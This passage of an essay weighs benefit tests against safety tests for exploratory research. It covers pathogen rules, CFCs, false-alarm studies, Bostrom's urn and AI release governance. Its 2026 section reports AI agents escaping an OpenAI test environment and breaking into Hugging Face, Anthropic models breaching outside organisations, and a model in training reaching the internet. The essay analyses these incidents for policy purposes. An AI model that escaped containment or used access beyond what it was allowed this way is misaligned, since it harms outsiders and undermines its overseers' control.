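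But the developers had advantages that exploratory projects lack. They knew which benefit to measure, infections were common enough for trials to produce an answer in months, and before the results came in, governments had promised to buy doses. If a treatment takes ten years to show an effect, requiring proof of that effect delays approval by ten years, however quickly officials work. Officials could instead accept an early sign of benefit, such as lower cholesterol, but the heart drugs of the 1980s show how that can go wrong.

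A government can therefore reduce the harm from a benefit test by hiring more reviewers, setting deadlines and paying for trials. But the proof itself still takes time and money, and good products whose benefits can't be proven are still lost. None of the studies of the 1962 law isolates this remaining harm. The comparison with Britain comes closest, because Britain had a safety review without a formal benefit test for eight years, but the two countries also differed in how they supervised trials and how quickly they made decisions.

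### A risk-benefit test for pathogen research

The gain-of-function research that worries governments involves making a pathogen more transmissible or virulent to study it. Its benefits are much harder to specify than those of a drug or device, which officials review for a stated use. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters hoped such work would help people recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic.

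In October 2014, after accidents involving anthrax and bird flu at US government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause stopped 21 projects, but agencies could make exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security. Under this crude benefit test, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) allowed 10 projects to continue, five on influenza and five on MERS.

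During the pause, the NIH paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. Its report, published in 2016, ran to about a thousand pages. The analysts modelled how outbreaks might start and spread. They concluded that records of laboratory accidents were too poor to give reliable absolute probabilities, so they mainly estimated how much more dangerous an altered virus would be than the natural one.

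They interviewed researchers and public health experts and asked what each kind of experiment could contribute to basic knowledge, surveillance, vaccines and treatments, but did not quantify most of the benefits. For each contribution, they asked whether a safer method could provide it and what else would have to happen before anyone benefited. For example, altering a virus to grow faster already helps manufacturers make vaccine, but knowing which mutations help bird flu spread is useful for surveillance only if health agencies collect and sequence enough wild viruses to notice those mutations.

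This was a sensible way to treat benefits that nobody could quantify, because it eliminated some weak claims without inventing a value for the rest. But it left relative risks in numbers and benefits in words, so nobody could subtract one from the other, and the decision still required someone's judgement.

A break-even analysis would have faced the same difficulty in estimating the risk. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Its expected toll is 100 deaths, so it breaks even if it has a 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives. Scientists could sensibly debate whether it does, but experts did not agree even roughly on the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that a laboratory did such work. Fouchier calculated that an infection would escape from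 his own laboratory and spread less than once in 33 billion years, a risk more than three million times smaller than even their lower figure. Some of the gap reflects extra precautions in Fouchier's laboratory, but with estimates that far apart, the same experiment can pass or fail by an enormous margin depending on which one is used.

### What the reviewers decided

The government ended the pause in December 2017, more than three years after it began, and replaced it with case-by-case review. When a funding agency expected a project to create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, it had to refer the project to a committee at the Department of Health and Human Services. The committee had to judge whether the potential benefits to society justified the risks, and whether researchers could answer the same question equally well with a safer method.

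The department had reviewed three projects by January 2023, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the system. The department cleared the first two, both influenza projects connected with Kawaoka and Fouchier, in 2018. It has not publicly reported refusing any project.

The committee saw only three projects in five years, too few to show whether it weighed risks and benefits well. It may have seen so few because such experiments are rare, because scientists avoided proposing them, or because agencies didn't refer them. The auditors criticised the referral instructions, which covered research "reasonably anticipated" to create such a pathogen but didn't explain how likely that had to be. Careful review makes little difference if most of the disputed work never reaches the committee.

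The pause stopped 11 projects for up to three years, whatever their individual merits, while officials worked out what the test should be. The test itself is not publicly known to have stopped any. Someone comparing research before 2014 with research after 2017 could easily blame the test for losses caused by the pause.

### The rules since 2025

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a policy that covered more pathogens and more kinds of experiment. A department would still have had to weigh risks against benefits for projects in the higher-risk category. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The journal *Science* reported that the NIH suspended dozens of pathogen studies that summer.

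The replacement policy, dated 20 July 2026, arrived more than ten months late. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the policy bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist useful treatments. The government may fund a project that only potentially falls in this category after a risk-benefit analysis, a plan to reduce the danger and a review by an independent body.

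The 2026 policy applies a safety test to the most dangerous work and a risk-benefit test to the doubtful cases. A scientist can't get a banned experiment approved by showing that it would probably save lives. This is defensible for work with a small chance of a catastrophe, since nobody has produced risk estimates good enough to compare with the benefits. But whether anyone considers an experiment's benefits now depends on whether it is judged to pose a "substantial risk" or only a potential one.

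A virologist might grow a virus in the presence of a new drug to find out how resistance develops. The experiment could help doctors use the drug well, but it could also produce a resistant virus. Her institution has to decide whether the experiment is banned, potentially banned or ordinary research. If it gets this wrong, it may lose funding and face up to five years of ineligibility, so it has good reason to be cautious. The virologist may well choose another project before any official weighs the benefits.

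In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the case-by-case treatment of doubtful work because no list can anticipate everything biologists might do. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the vague wording will confuse people about what the government will fund. Both points seem right, and much depends on the guidance that agencies have until November 2026 to issue.

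### Gates inside companies

Companies have a strong interest in stopping bad projects without losing good ones, and many use a system called Stage-Gate. A team develops a product in stages, and at the end of each stage, managers judge the project against set criteria, such as expected sales and technical feasibility, before releasing more money.

In *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, Sethi and Iqbal (2008) surveyed 120 projects that had gone through a stage-gate system. Projects were less flexible where managers repeatedly enforced strict, objective criteria. Inflexible teams learned less during development, particularly when technology in their field was changing quickly. Novel products from teams that had failed to learn did worse in the market. Letting a project through on condition that it met a criterion later did not solve the problem.

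Requiring researchers to show benefits first can harm approved projects as well as block others. Suppose the chemist gets her money by promising a coating for hospital door handles, then finds that the polymer works better on ships' hulls. If reviewers at every later stage ask how many hospital infections she will prevent, her safest choice is to keep working on door handles, so the reviews discourage her from following what she learned.

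The survey links strict gates to poor results but can't prove that the gates caused them. Managers may have imposed stricter criteria on projects that already looked troubled, and people who worked on a failed product may blame the process. Companies can measure market performance only for products they launched, so the results don't show how many bad projects the gates rightly stopped. Managers' estimates of profit, like investors' forecasts, also leave out harm to outsiders.

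The right amount of strictness may also depend on the team. *Between flexibility and discipline in new product development* (Robey, Hellman and colleagues, 2019) found that experienced teams gain more from flexibility and inexperienced ones from structure, although even the most expert teams benefit from some structure. A regulator can't easily set looser rules for developers whose staff seem more capable. It could instead let every developer change its expected benefit from one gate to the next, provided the developer explains what it learned and checks the new use for new harms.

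## Who is exposed to errors made during the search, and can they be undone?

A company's internal approval reviews protect its own money. Whether they also protect outsiders depends on whether its failures stay inside the laboratory. If they all do, outsiders have little to complain about. If some harm people outside, it matters whether the damage can be undone and whether those people had agreed to the risk.

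Suppose a chemistry laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a spill that does $1 million of damage to its neighbours, and a clean-up can reverse nine-tenths of it. The expected lasting damage is 0.001 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $100 a year. A second laboratory has the same accident rate but works on a pathogen that could do $1 trillion of irreversible damage, so its expected lasting damage is $1 billion a year. Both laboratories are at the exploratory stage and equally careful, so knowing the stage isn't enough to judge whether trial and error is fair to the neighbours.

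### A missed harm: CFCs

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a report on the histories of 14 hazards and whether earlier action could have reduced the harm. It dates the first warnings to 1896 for radiation, 1898 for asbestos and 1974 for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs).

Chemists working for General Motors developed CFCs in 1928 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. Their leader, Thomas Midgley, demonstrated the gas in 1930 by inhaling it and blowing out a candle. CFCs would have passed any safety test of the time, and a cost-benefit test too, because they made refrigerators much less dangerous. A limited trial would not have revealed the damage to the ozone layer, which came from decades of accumulated emissions. In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs throughout the atmosphere and wrote that they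 posed no conceivable hazard.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that sunlight would break CFCs apart in the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. But manufacturers called the theory unproven, and world production rose again after a temporary fall. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, 13 years after the warning. Slides from a 2013 call (CHE, 2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

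Governments could stop the production of CFCs but could not remove the gas already released. The most common CFC stays in the air for about 100 years on average, so roughly three-quarters of what people released in 1996 is still there (e^−0.3 = 0.74). Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover in about 2066. Some replacements also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to agree to cut those too.

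Nobody could reasonably have stopped CFCs in 1930. By 1974 there was a good theory that they destroyed ozone, but no measured loss. A rule requiring proof of harm before any restriction would have delayed action until at least 1985. The early warning offered a chance to reduce emissions while there was less gas that would have to clear from the atmosphere.

The European Environment Agency argues that prevention usually has tangible, short-term costs that fall on identifiable people, while the costs of failing to act are less tangible, more widely spread and later. Thierer claims nearly the opposite, that the losses from precaution go unseen. Thierer seems right about drugs, because an injury often appears in an identifiable patient within months, while the agency seems right about spray cans, because no doctor can trace a skin cancer to one.

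These histories can't show how often regulators miss a harm, because the editors selected cases in which somebody had missed one. In a review that shares the book's title, *Late lessons from early warnings*, Maynard observed that nobody knows how often regulators get things right.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

When the European Environment Agency's editors were preparing the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, they asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but got no suitable ones. The second volume (2013) included a chapter meant to fill this gap, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Hansen and Tickner searched books, papers and websites, interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. Most came from a few critics of regulation, including Wildavsky.

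Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk didn't exist. They checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies, then national ones, then journal articles. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still too weak or disputed to decide.

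| How Hansen and Tickner classified the case | Example |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | Acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests |
| The evidence was undecided | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| No government acted | The alleged link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | Nuclear power, where waste and cost mattered too |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | Nitrites in meat, which prevent botulism but can form carcinogens |
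| Genuine false alarm | Saccharin, swine flu, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

Only the last row, with four cases, met their definition. The most harmful was the US government's decision in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. This precaution exposed millions of healthy people to a new product. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped, after reports of a rare paralysing illness. The chapter gives a rate of one case per 100,000 to 200,000 people vaccinated, which implies 200 to 400 cases of the illness.

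Hansen and Tickner's evidence doesn't support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms. Their 88 cases are complaints that critics happened to publish, not a sample of regulators' decisions, and would not include a drug that no company developed because of the rules. Their standard is also one-sided because it doesn't count cases with undecided evidence as false alarms. If governments had acted in all 29 or so undecided cases and half turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 18.

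Hansen and Tickner also define a false alarm more narrowly than a cost-benefit test requires. A product can carry a real risk and still be worth having. Stopping it would be a false alarm under a cost-benefit test, but Hansen and Tickner would classify it as a real risk. Their study does show that critics of precaution have often given bad examples.

Only one of the four genuine cases, food irradiation, involved holding back a technology. The FDA withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after studies found harm in animals, and approved no further foods until the 1980s. The US agriculture department later estimated the benefits of irradiation at more than twice the costs. But many shoppers didn't want irradiated food even after the FDA allowed it, so the delay may have done little harm. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about false alarms at the exploratory stage.

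### Bostrom's urn

A regulator who weighs missed harms against false alarms assumes that people will survive either error. Nick Bostrom questioned this assumption in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without looking. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people don't know how to uninvent a technology.

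"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" by Nick Bostrom uses an altered history of nuclear weapons as its main example. Building a bomb takes rare materials and a large industry, but physicists didn't know that before they investigated. If anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery, a few murderous people could have destroyed city after city. Wildavsky's case for small failures doesn't apply here, because it assumes that people survive a failure and can learn from it.

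The usual reply is that stopping research carries risks too. Suppose existing technology brings a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year. If research stops, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. Now suppose further research raises the annual chance to 0.8% for ten years, but then produces a defence that cuts it to 0.1%. The chance over the century falls to 16%. If the defence never arrives and the annual chance stays at 0.8%, the chance over the century rises to 55%. The dispute is therefore largely about whether research produces defences faster than dangers. Stopping everyone would also require somebody powerful enough to do it, and that power would be dangerous too.

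Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, uses the term "recipes for ruin" for cheap, simple instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. He points out that whether something is such a recipe depends partly on the order of discovery, since a pathogen is far less dangerous to people who are already immune. He thinks people are likely to find such recipes eventually under present institutions. He also notes that the most convincing evidence of a danger would be a detailed route to catastrophe, which responsible people hesitate to write down. If the burden of proof falls on the objector, the worst dangers may therefore be the hardest to establish in public.

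The urn metaphor understates how much people can learn about a technology's dangers before they develop it. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded, correctly, that it couldn't. That calculation was a safety test for one specified danger at the exploratory stage, and it required no forecast of benefits. But such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one of its ingredients would behave. Fallout reached people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

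### When it is fair to put others at risk

The fishermen had no part in the American weapons programme. If people had an absolute right not to face any risk without consenting, nobody would be allowed to drive a car or light a stove in a block of flats. But if only the total of benefits and harms mattered, a company would be allowed to endanger a village whenever a city gained enough.

Suppose a factory exposes each of 1,000 villagers to a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, or one expected death, and gives a nearby city benefits worth $20 million. An official who values preventing one death at $13 million would approve the factory, although the villagers get nothing. The factory's owner could offer each villager $13,000, a total of $13 million, and still leave a gain of $7 million. If the owner refuses to pay anything, the villagers bear the risk for the city's benefit without compensation. If the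 villagers refuse the money, the official's $13 million figure was probably too low for them.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson takes a middle position, arguing that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that also works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly all of them benefit from being able to drive. Ordinary laboratories may also qualify, because someone who lives near one faces a tiny risk and benefits from medicines developed in others. The argument is weaker when one laboratory imposes a risk thousands of times larger than the others do, because the risk to its neighbours then far outweighs what they gain.

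### Rules for research on people

Research ethics has the most developed rules on consent. Under the US rules on human subjects (45 CFR 46.111), a review board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable relative to any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge researchers can reasonably expect to gain. Researchers must also minimise the risks, choose subjects fairly and, with some exceptions, obtain informed consent. A board can therefore approve a trial even if the volunteers gain nothing, because the expected knowledge counts as a benefit.

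The same rule tells boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained among the risks of the research. This is sensible for most studies, because a board reviewing a sleep experiment can't forecast what governments will do with the findings. But the rule leaves a serious gap when the knowledge itself is dangerous. A board could count a virus study's important findings as a benefit and ignore the possibility that someone would misuse them, which is one reason pathogen research needed a separate review.

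The rules also protect only the people researchers study. They don't cover someone who catches an escaped virus, or a company whose computers an experimental program breaks into. Bystanders, who never agreed to take part, therefore have less protection under these rules than volunteers.

### Substitutes for the public's consent

Researchers can't get signed consent from everyone an escape might harm. In emergency medicine, where many patients are unconscious, the FDA has since 1996 allowed some trials without individual consent if researchers first consult the local community and publicise the trial. In one trial of a blood substitute, residents of the cities involved could opt out by wearing a special bracelet. Most of them probably never heard of the trial, so this was a rather weak form of consent.

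A local government can also decide on residents' behalf. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the risks. The board recommended letting the work proceed with extra precautions, and the council agreed early in 1977. The process delayed some scientists by several months and gave the people nearest the laboratories a real say. Local review suits dangers that stay local, but if an organism or a computer program could reach another continent, a council represents only a few of the people at risk.

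Compensation is another partial substitute. The CHE slides recommend faster payments to victims without proof of fault, and bonds that developers of hazardous technologies would post in advance. A bond covers damage that a company couldn't otherwise pay for. The regulator only needs to estimate the largest plausible loss to set the bond's size, and the lender has to judge how likely that loss is. But only large companies could post a $1 billion bond, and compensation can't help people who have died. It works best for repairable damage, so developers have more reason to seek agreement beforehand when they can't reverse a harm.

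### AI models that reached outsiders before release

Several AI developers found in 2026 that exploratory work on their most capable models affected people other than those doing it. Much of the case for leaving exploratory work alone assumes that it affects only the people doing it.

In July, AI agents (programs in which a model uses software tools to pursue a task by itself) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

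Unlike OpenAI's staff, Hugging Face hadn't chosen to work with experimental models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made this point in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, comparing the incident to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people on the ground.

The known damage was modest. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently related to the tests, and that Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or data. Most of the harm therefore seems reversible, although nobody can undo the exposure of private data. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also alleges that OpenAI models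 accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had also breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. That may be a fair complaint about the lawsuit, but it doesn't reassure outsiders, since it means more than one company was exposing them to risk.

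The complaint says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time the state sued. The larger figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Nobody outside the company seems to know how many tests it ran, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. But if the figures are right, other developers could have learned from only about a third of these failures.

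### What the state asks a court to weigh

California sued in November 2026, claiming that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance and that the company had misled people about its safety. International Business Times UK reports that the state says testing models *unsafely* is worth less to society than the damage it could do to companies, public bodies and people online. This is a cost-benefit test applied after the event, and its baseline is useful because the court could ask what OpenAI and the public gained from testing these models without better containment, which is mainly saved time and money. It wouldn't have to estimate what advanced AI is worth to the world.

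A test like that is much easier to apply at the exploratory stage than a full cost-benefit test, because the chemist with the polymer can state the cost of a fume hood but not the value of her research.

The lawsuit is weaker as a deterrent. The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would pay $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But a court might count violations differently, and the state also seeks a court order and any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter far more than the penalties.

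### Pauses and safety cases

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the July attack by pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The new security requirements caused significant costs and delays, and monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models being monitored.

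The improvements didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September a model in training got limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitors noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that if this system fails, all requests to the models stop until it recovers, though at first only for research on the most advanced models.

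On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). Ideally this would be a safety case as rigorous as those in other dangerous industries, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and accepted that AI is harder to analyse than a reactor or an aircraft. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, under the guidelines a colleague writes a dissenting report on each safety case, any one of the senior leaders who review it can veto the run, and the company tells affected outsiders about an incident as soon as possible.

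This test covers safety but not benefits, and the company's own leaders judge the results. In November OpenAI named four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the organisations will get access to unreleased models and internal records, and will publish findings, but mentions no power to stop a run. Outside scrutiny is a clear improvement, but it still doesn't give the people at risk, or anyone who represents them, a say before the risk begins.

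OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, but says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the July attack showed why developers shouldn't rely on isolation alone. Some containment also has to end when employees start using a model for practical work, because a model that can't reach anything isn't much use to them. A check only at the point of sale would miss both training and internal use. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) similarly wants safeguards to cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

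### Model weights that nobody can recall

A developer can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't do this once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using, altering and sharing them. The developer can ask those people to delete their copies but can't make them do so.

Gans's argument for releasing a technology to learn about it depends on being able to withdraw the technology, so it doesn't support publishing the weights of a model whose dangers are still unclear. A developer can instead offer the model through its own service first, watch what goes wrong, and decide later whether to publish the weights. However, this won't show what users would do after removing the safeguards.

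Even a restricted release can become permanent without the developer intending it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Theft could also lead to the permanent release of a model that its developer never meant to share.

Permanence also has advantages. Users of a downloaded model don't lose it when a company changes its terms or shuts down, and researchers can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. These are good reasons to publish the weights of models that seem safe, and they may justify some risk, but they don't make a mistake easier to correct.

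### Where the risk is smaller

| Activity | Do failures stay inside? | Can people undo the harm? | Have those affected agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymer in a dish | Almost always | Usually | The chemist has |
| Ordinary drug trial | Mostly | Sometimes | Yes |
| CFCs on general sale | No | Over many decades | No |
| OpenAI's July 2026 tests | No | Apparently, for the most part | No |
| Published weights of a dangerous model | No | Not by recalling them | No |

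The 2026 incidents show that exploratory work can affect people other than the explorers, but not that most of it endangers them. The models involved were good at breaking into computers, could take many actions without supervision, and had a route to the internet that their developers hadn't closed. A student's small model for recognising birdsong has none of these features, and neither does the chemist's work. If a government made both of them write a safety case because of what happened at Hugging Face, it would cause many false alarms and prevent almost no harm.

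The incidents also do not support a benefit test during the search. Hugging Face would have been no safer if OpenAI had first proved that its models would help doctors. Hugging Face needed OpenAI to know what its models could do and to stop them from reaching other people's systems. A developer can produce evidence about both without forecasting benefits.

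## What AI release decisions ask about benefits, and whether it can be answered

By the end of 2026, a company that wanted to release a powerful AI model faced several requirements, some set by governments and some by the company itself. Nearly all of them covered safety but not benefits. The main exception applied to US federal agencies, which had to state the benefits they expected from an AI system before relying on it for important decisions.

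### The US government's review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at breaking into computers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified method for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".

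The only benefit the order covers is stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, which early access for trusted partners is supposed to provide. The order includes no test of whether a model would be useful, and by its own terms it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

The 30 days were a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

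*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews in August but had not published it by mid-October. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Companies are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and their own employees may have only limited access to it during the review.

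The framework leaves out open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it explicitly avoids restricting them after release. This seems backwards for a safety test, since nobody can recall published weights. One reason may be that the review depends on goodwill, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which make some of the best open models, have little incentive to cooperate with Washington. But the government could have asked American developers of open models to take part.

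Even for closed models, the review could miss a lot. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to participate, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

### The September accord

On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three.

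The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord, and none of the quoted text calls for a company to weigh benefits. The outside auditor checks whether the company's controls work as intended. This is narrower than a safety test, because the controls could all work as intended and still be too weak.

CNA (2026) reports that the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on deadlines of 31 December for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their controls. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. The accord creates no legal duties, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) noted in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the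 companies.

### Europe's rules on proceeding

The EU's AI Act mostly exempts exploratory research. Article 2 excludes models and systems built solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market or enters service. The second exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the law starts to apply roughly when outsiders could be affected.

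In the EU, a company that sells one of the most capable general-purpose AI models must assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks", but it doesn't need official permission to release the model. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for what is acceptable and must explain to the AI Office why they decided to proceed.

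A company's explanation has to cover risk, but it doesn't have to show that the model benefits anyone. As in other safety tests, judging a risk "acceptable" probably involves some view of the benefits.

### Where US agencies must state a benefit

The US budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, comes closest to a cost-benefit test. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that is a principal basis for government decisions or actions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must write an impact assessment that states the system's purpose and expected benefit, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis. The assessment also covers possible harms and costs, and an official must accept the remaining risk.

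The memorandum sets no ratio that benefits must reach. Its predecessor from the Biden administration, M-24-10, was stricter on this point because it directed agencies not to use an AI system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks.

An agency can usually answer the question because it knows what the system is for. Suppose an office wants software to sort disability claims, and claimants now wait 90 days on average. The office can predict that it will cut the wait to 60 days, test the software on old claims, and later check whether the wait fell. The office has a known use, a baseline and a measure of success, which the developer of the underlying general-purpose model lacks for most of what its customers will do.

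M-25-21 also lets an agency learn from a pilot without completing all the required practices, provided the pilot is small and short and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. People should be able to opt in where possible, and the agency should still follow the practices where it can. This is a simple way to require more as exposure grows.

### What the companies ask themselves

The introduction to version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the policy describes how the company tries to ensure that its models' benefits exceed their costs for the world at large. Earlier versions were closer to a pure safety test. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

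The newer aim can justify more risk than a fixed limit would, and a company that earns money from a release is a poor judge of that release's benefits. Version 3.2, from late April, adds a partial check. Anthropic says it allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

OpenAI's test considers only risk. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the same requirement applies during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal advisory group that assesses the remaining risk and tells the company's leaders whether it thinks the model is safe enough. The introduction to the *Frontier Governance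 Framework*, a May 2026 document on how OpenAI meets California and EU rules, says that highly capable models create significant benefits. OpenAI treats this as a premise, so its reviewers don't have to establish it for each model.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) similarly requires an adequate safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) says the company considers both benefits and risks, but gives no method for comparing them. Meta would not release a model whose remaining risk was high and would stop developing one whose risk was critical, and benefits don't seem to override these limits.

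| Gate and stage | Who decides | Safety question | Benefit question | Is a number required for benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409, before release to partners | NSA on coverage; developer on taking part | How capable is it at cyberattack? | None | No |
| White House accord, training and deployment | The company | Do its controls work? | None | No |
| EU AI Act, research before sale | Nobody | None under the Act | None | No |
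| EU Code, development to use | The company, overseen by the AI Office | Are systemic risks acceptable? | None | No |
| M-25-21, high-impact federal use | The agency | What harm could it do? | What benefit does the agency expect? | No, words can suffice |
| M-25-21, pilots | The agency's chief AI officer | Is it small, short and tracked? | Only where practicable | No |
| Anthropic | The company | How large is the catastrophic risk? | Do benefits exceed costs? | No |
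| OpenAI | Company leaders | Is severe risk sufficiently minimised? | None | No |
| Google DeepMind | Company reviewers | Is the safety case adequate? | None | No |
| Meta | Company leaders | Is the remaining risk below "high"? | Considered, without a set method | No |

### Restricted releases in 2026

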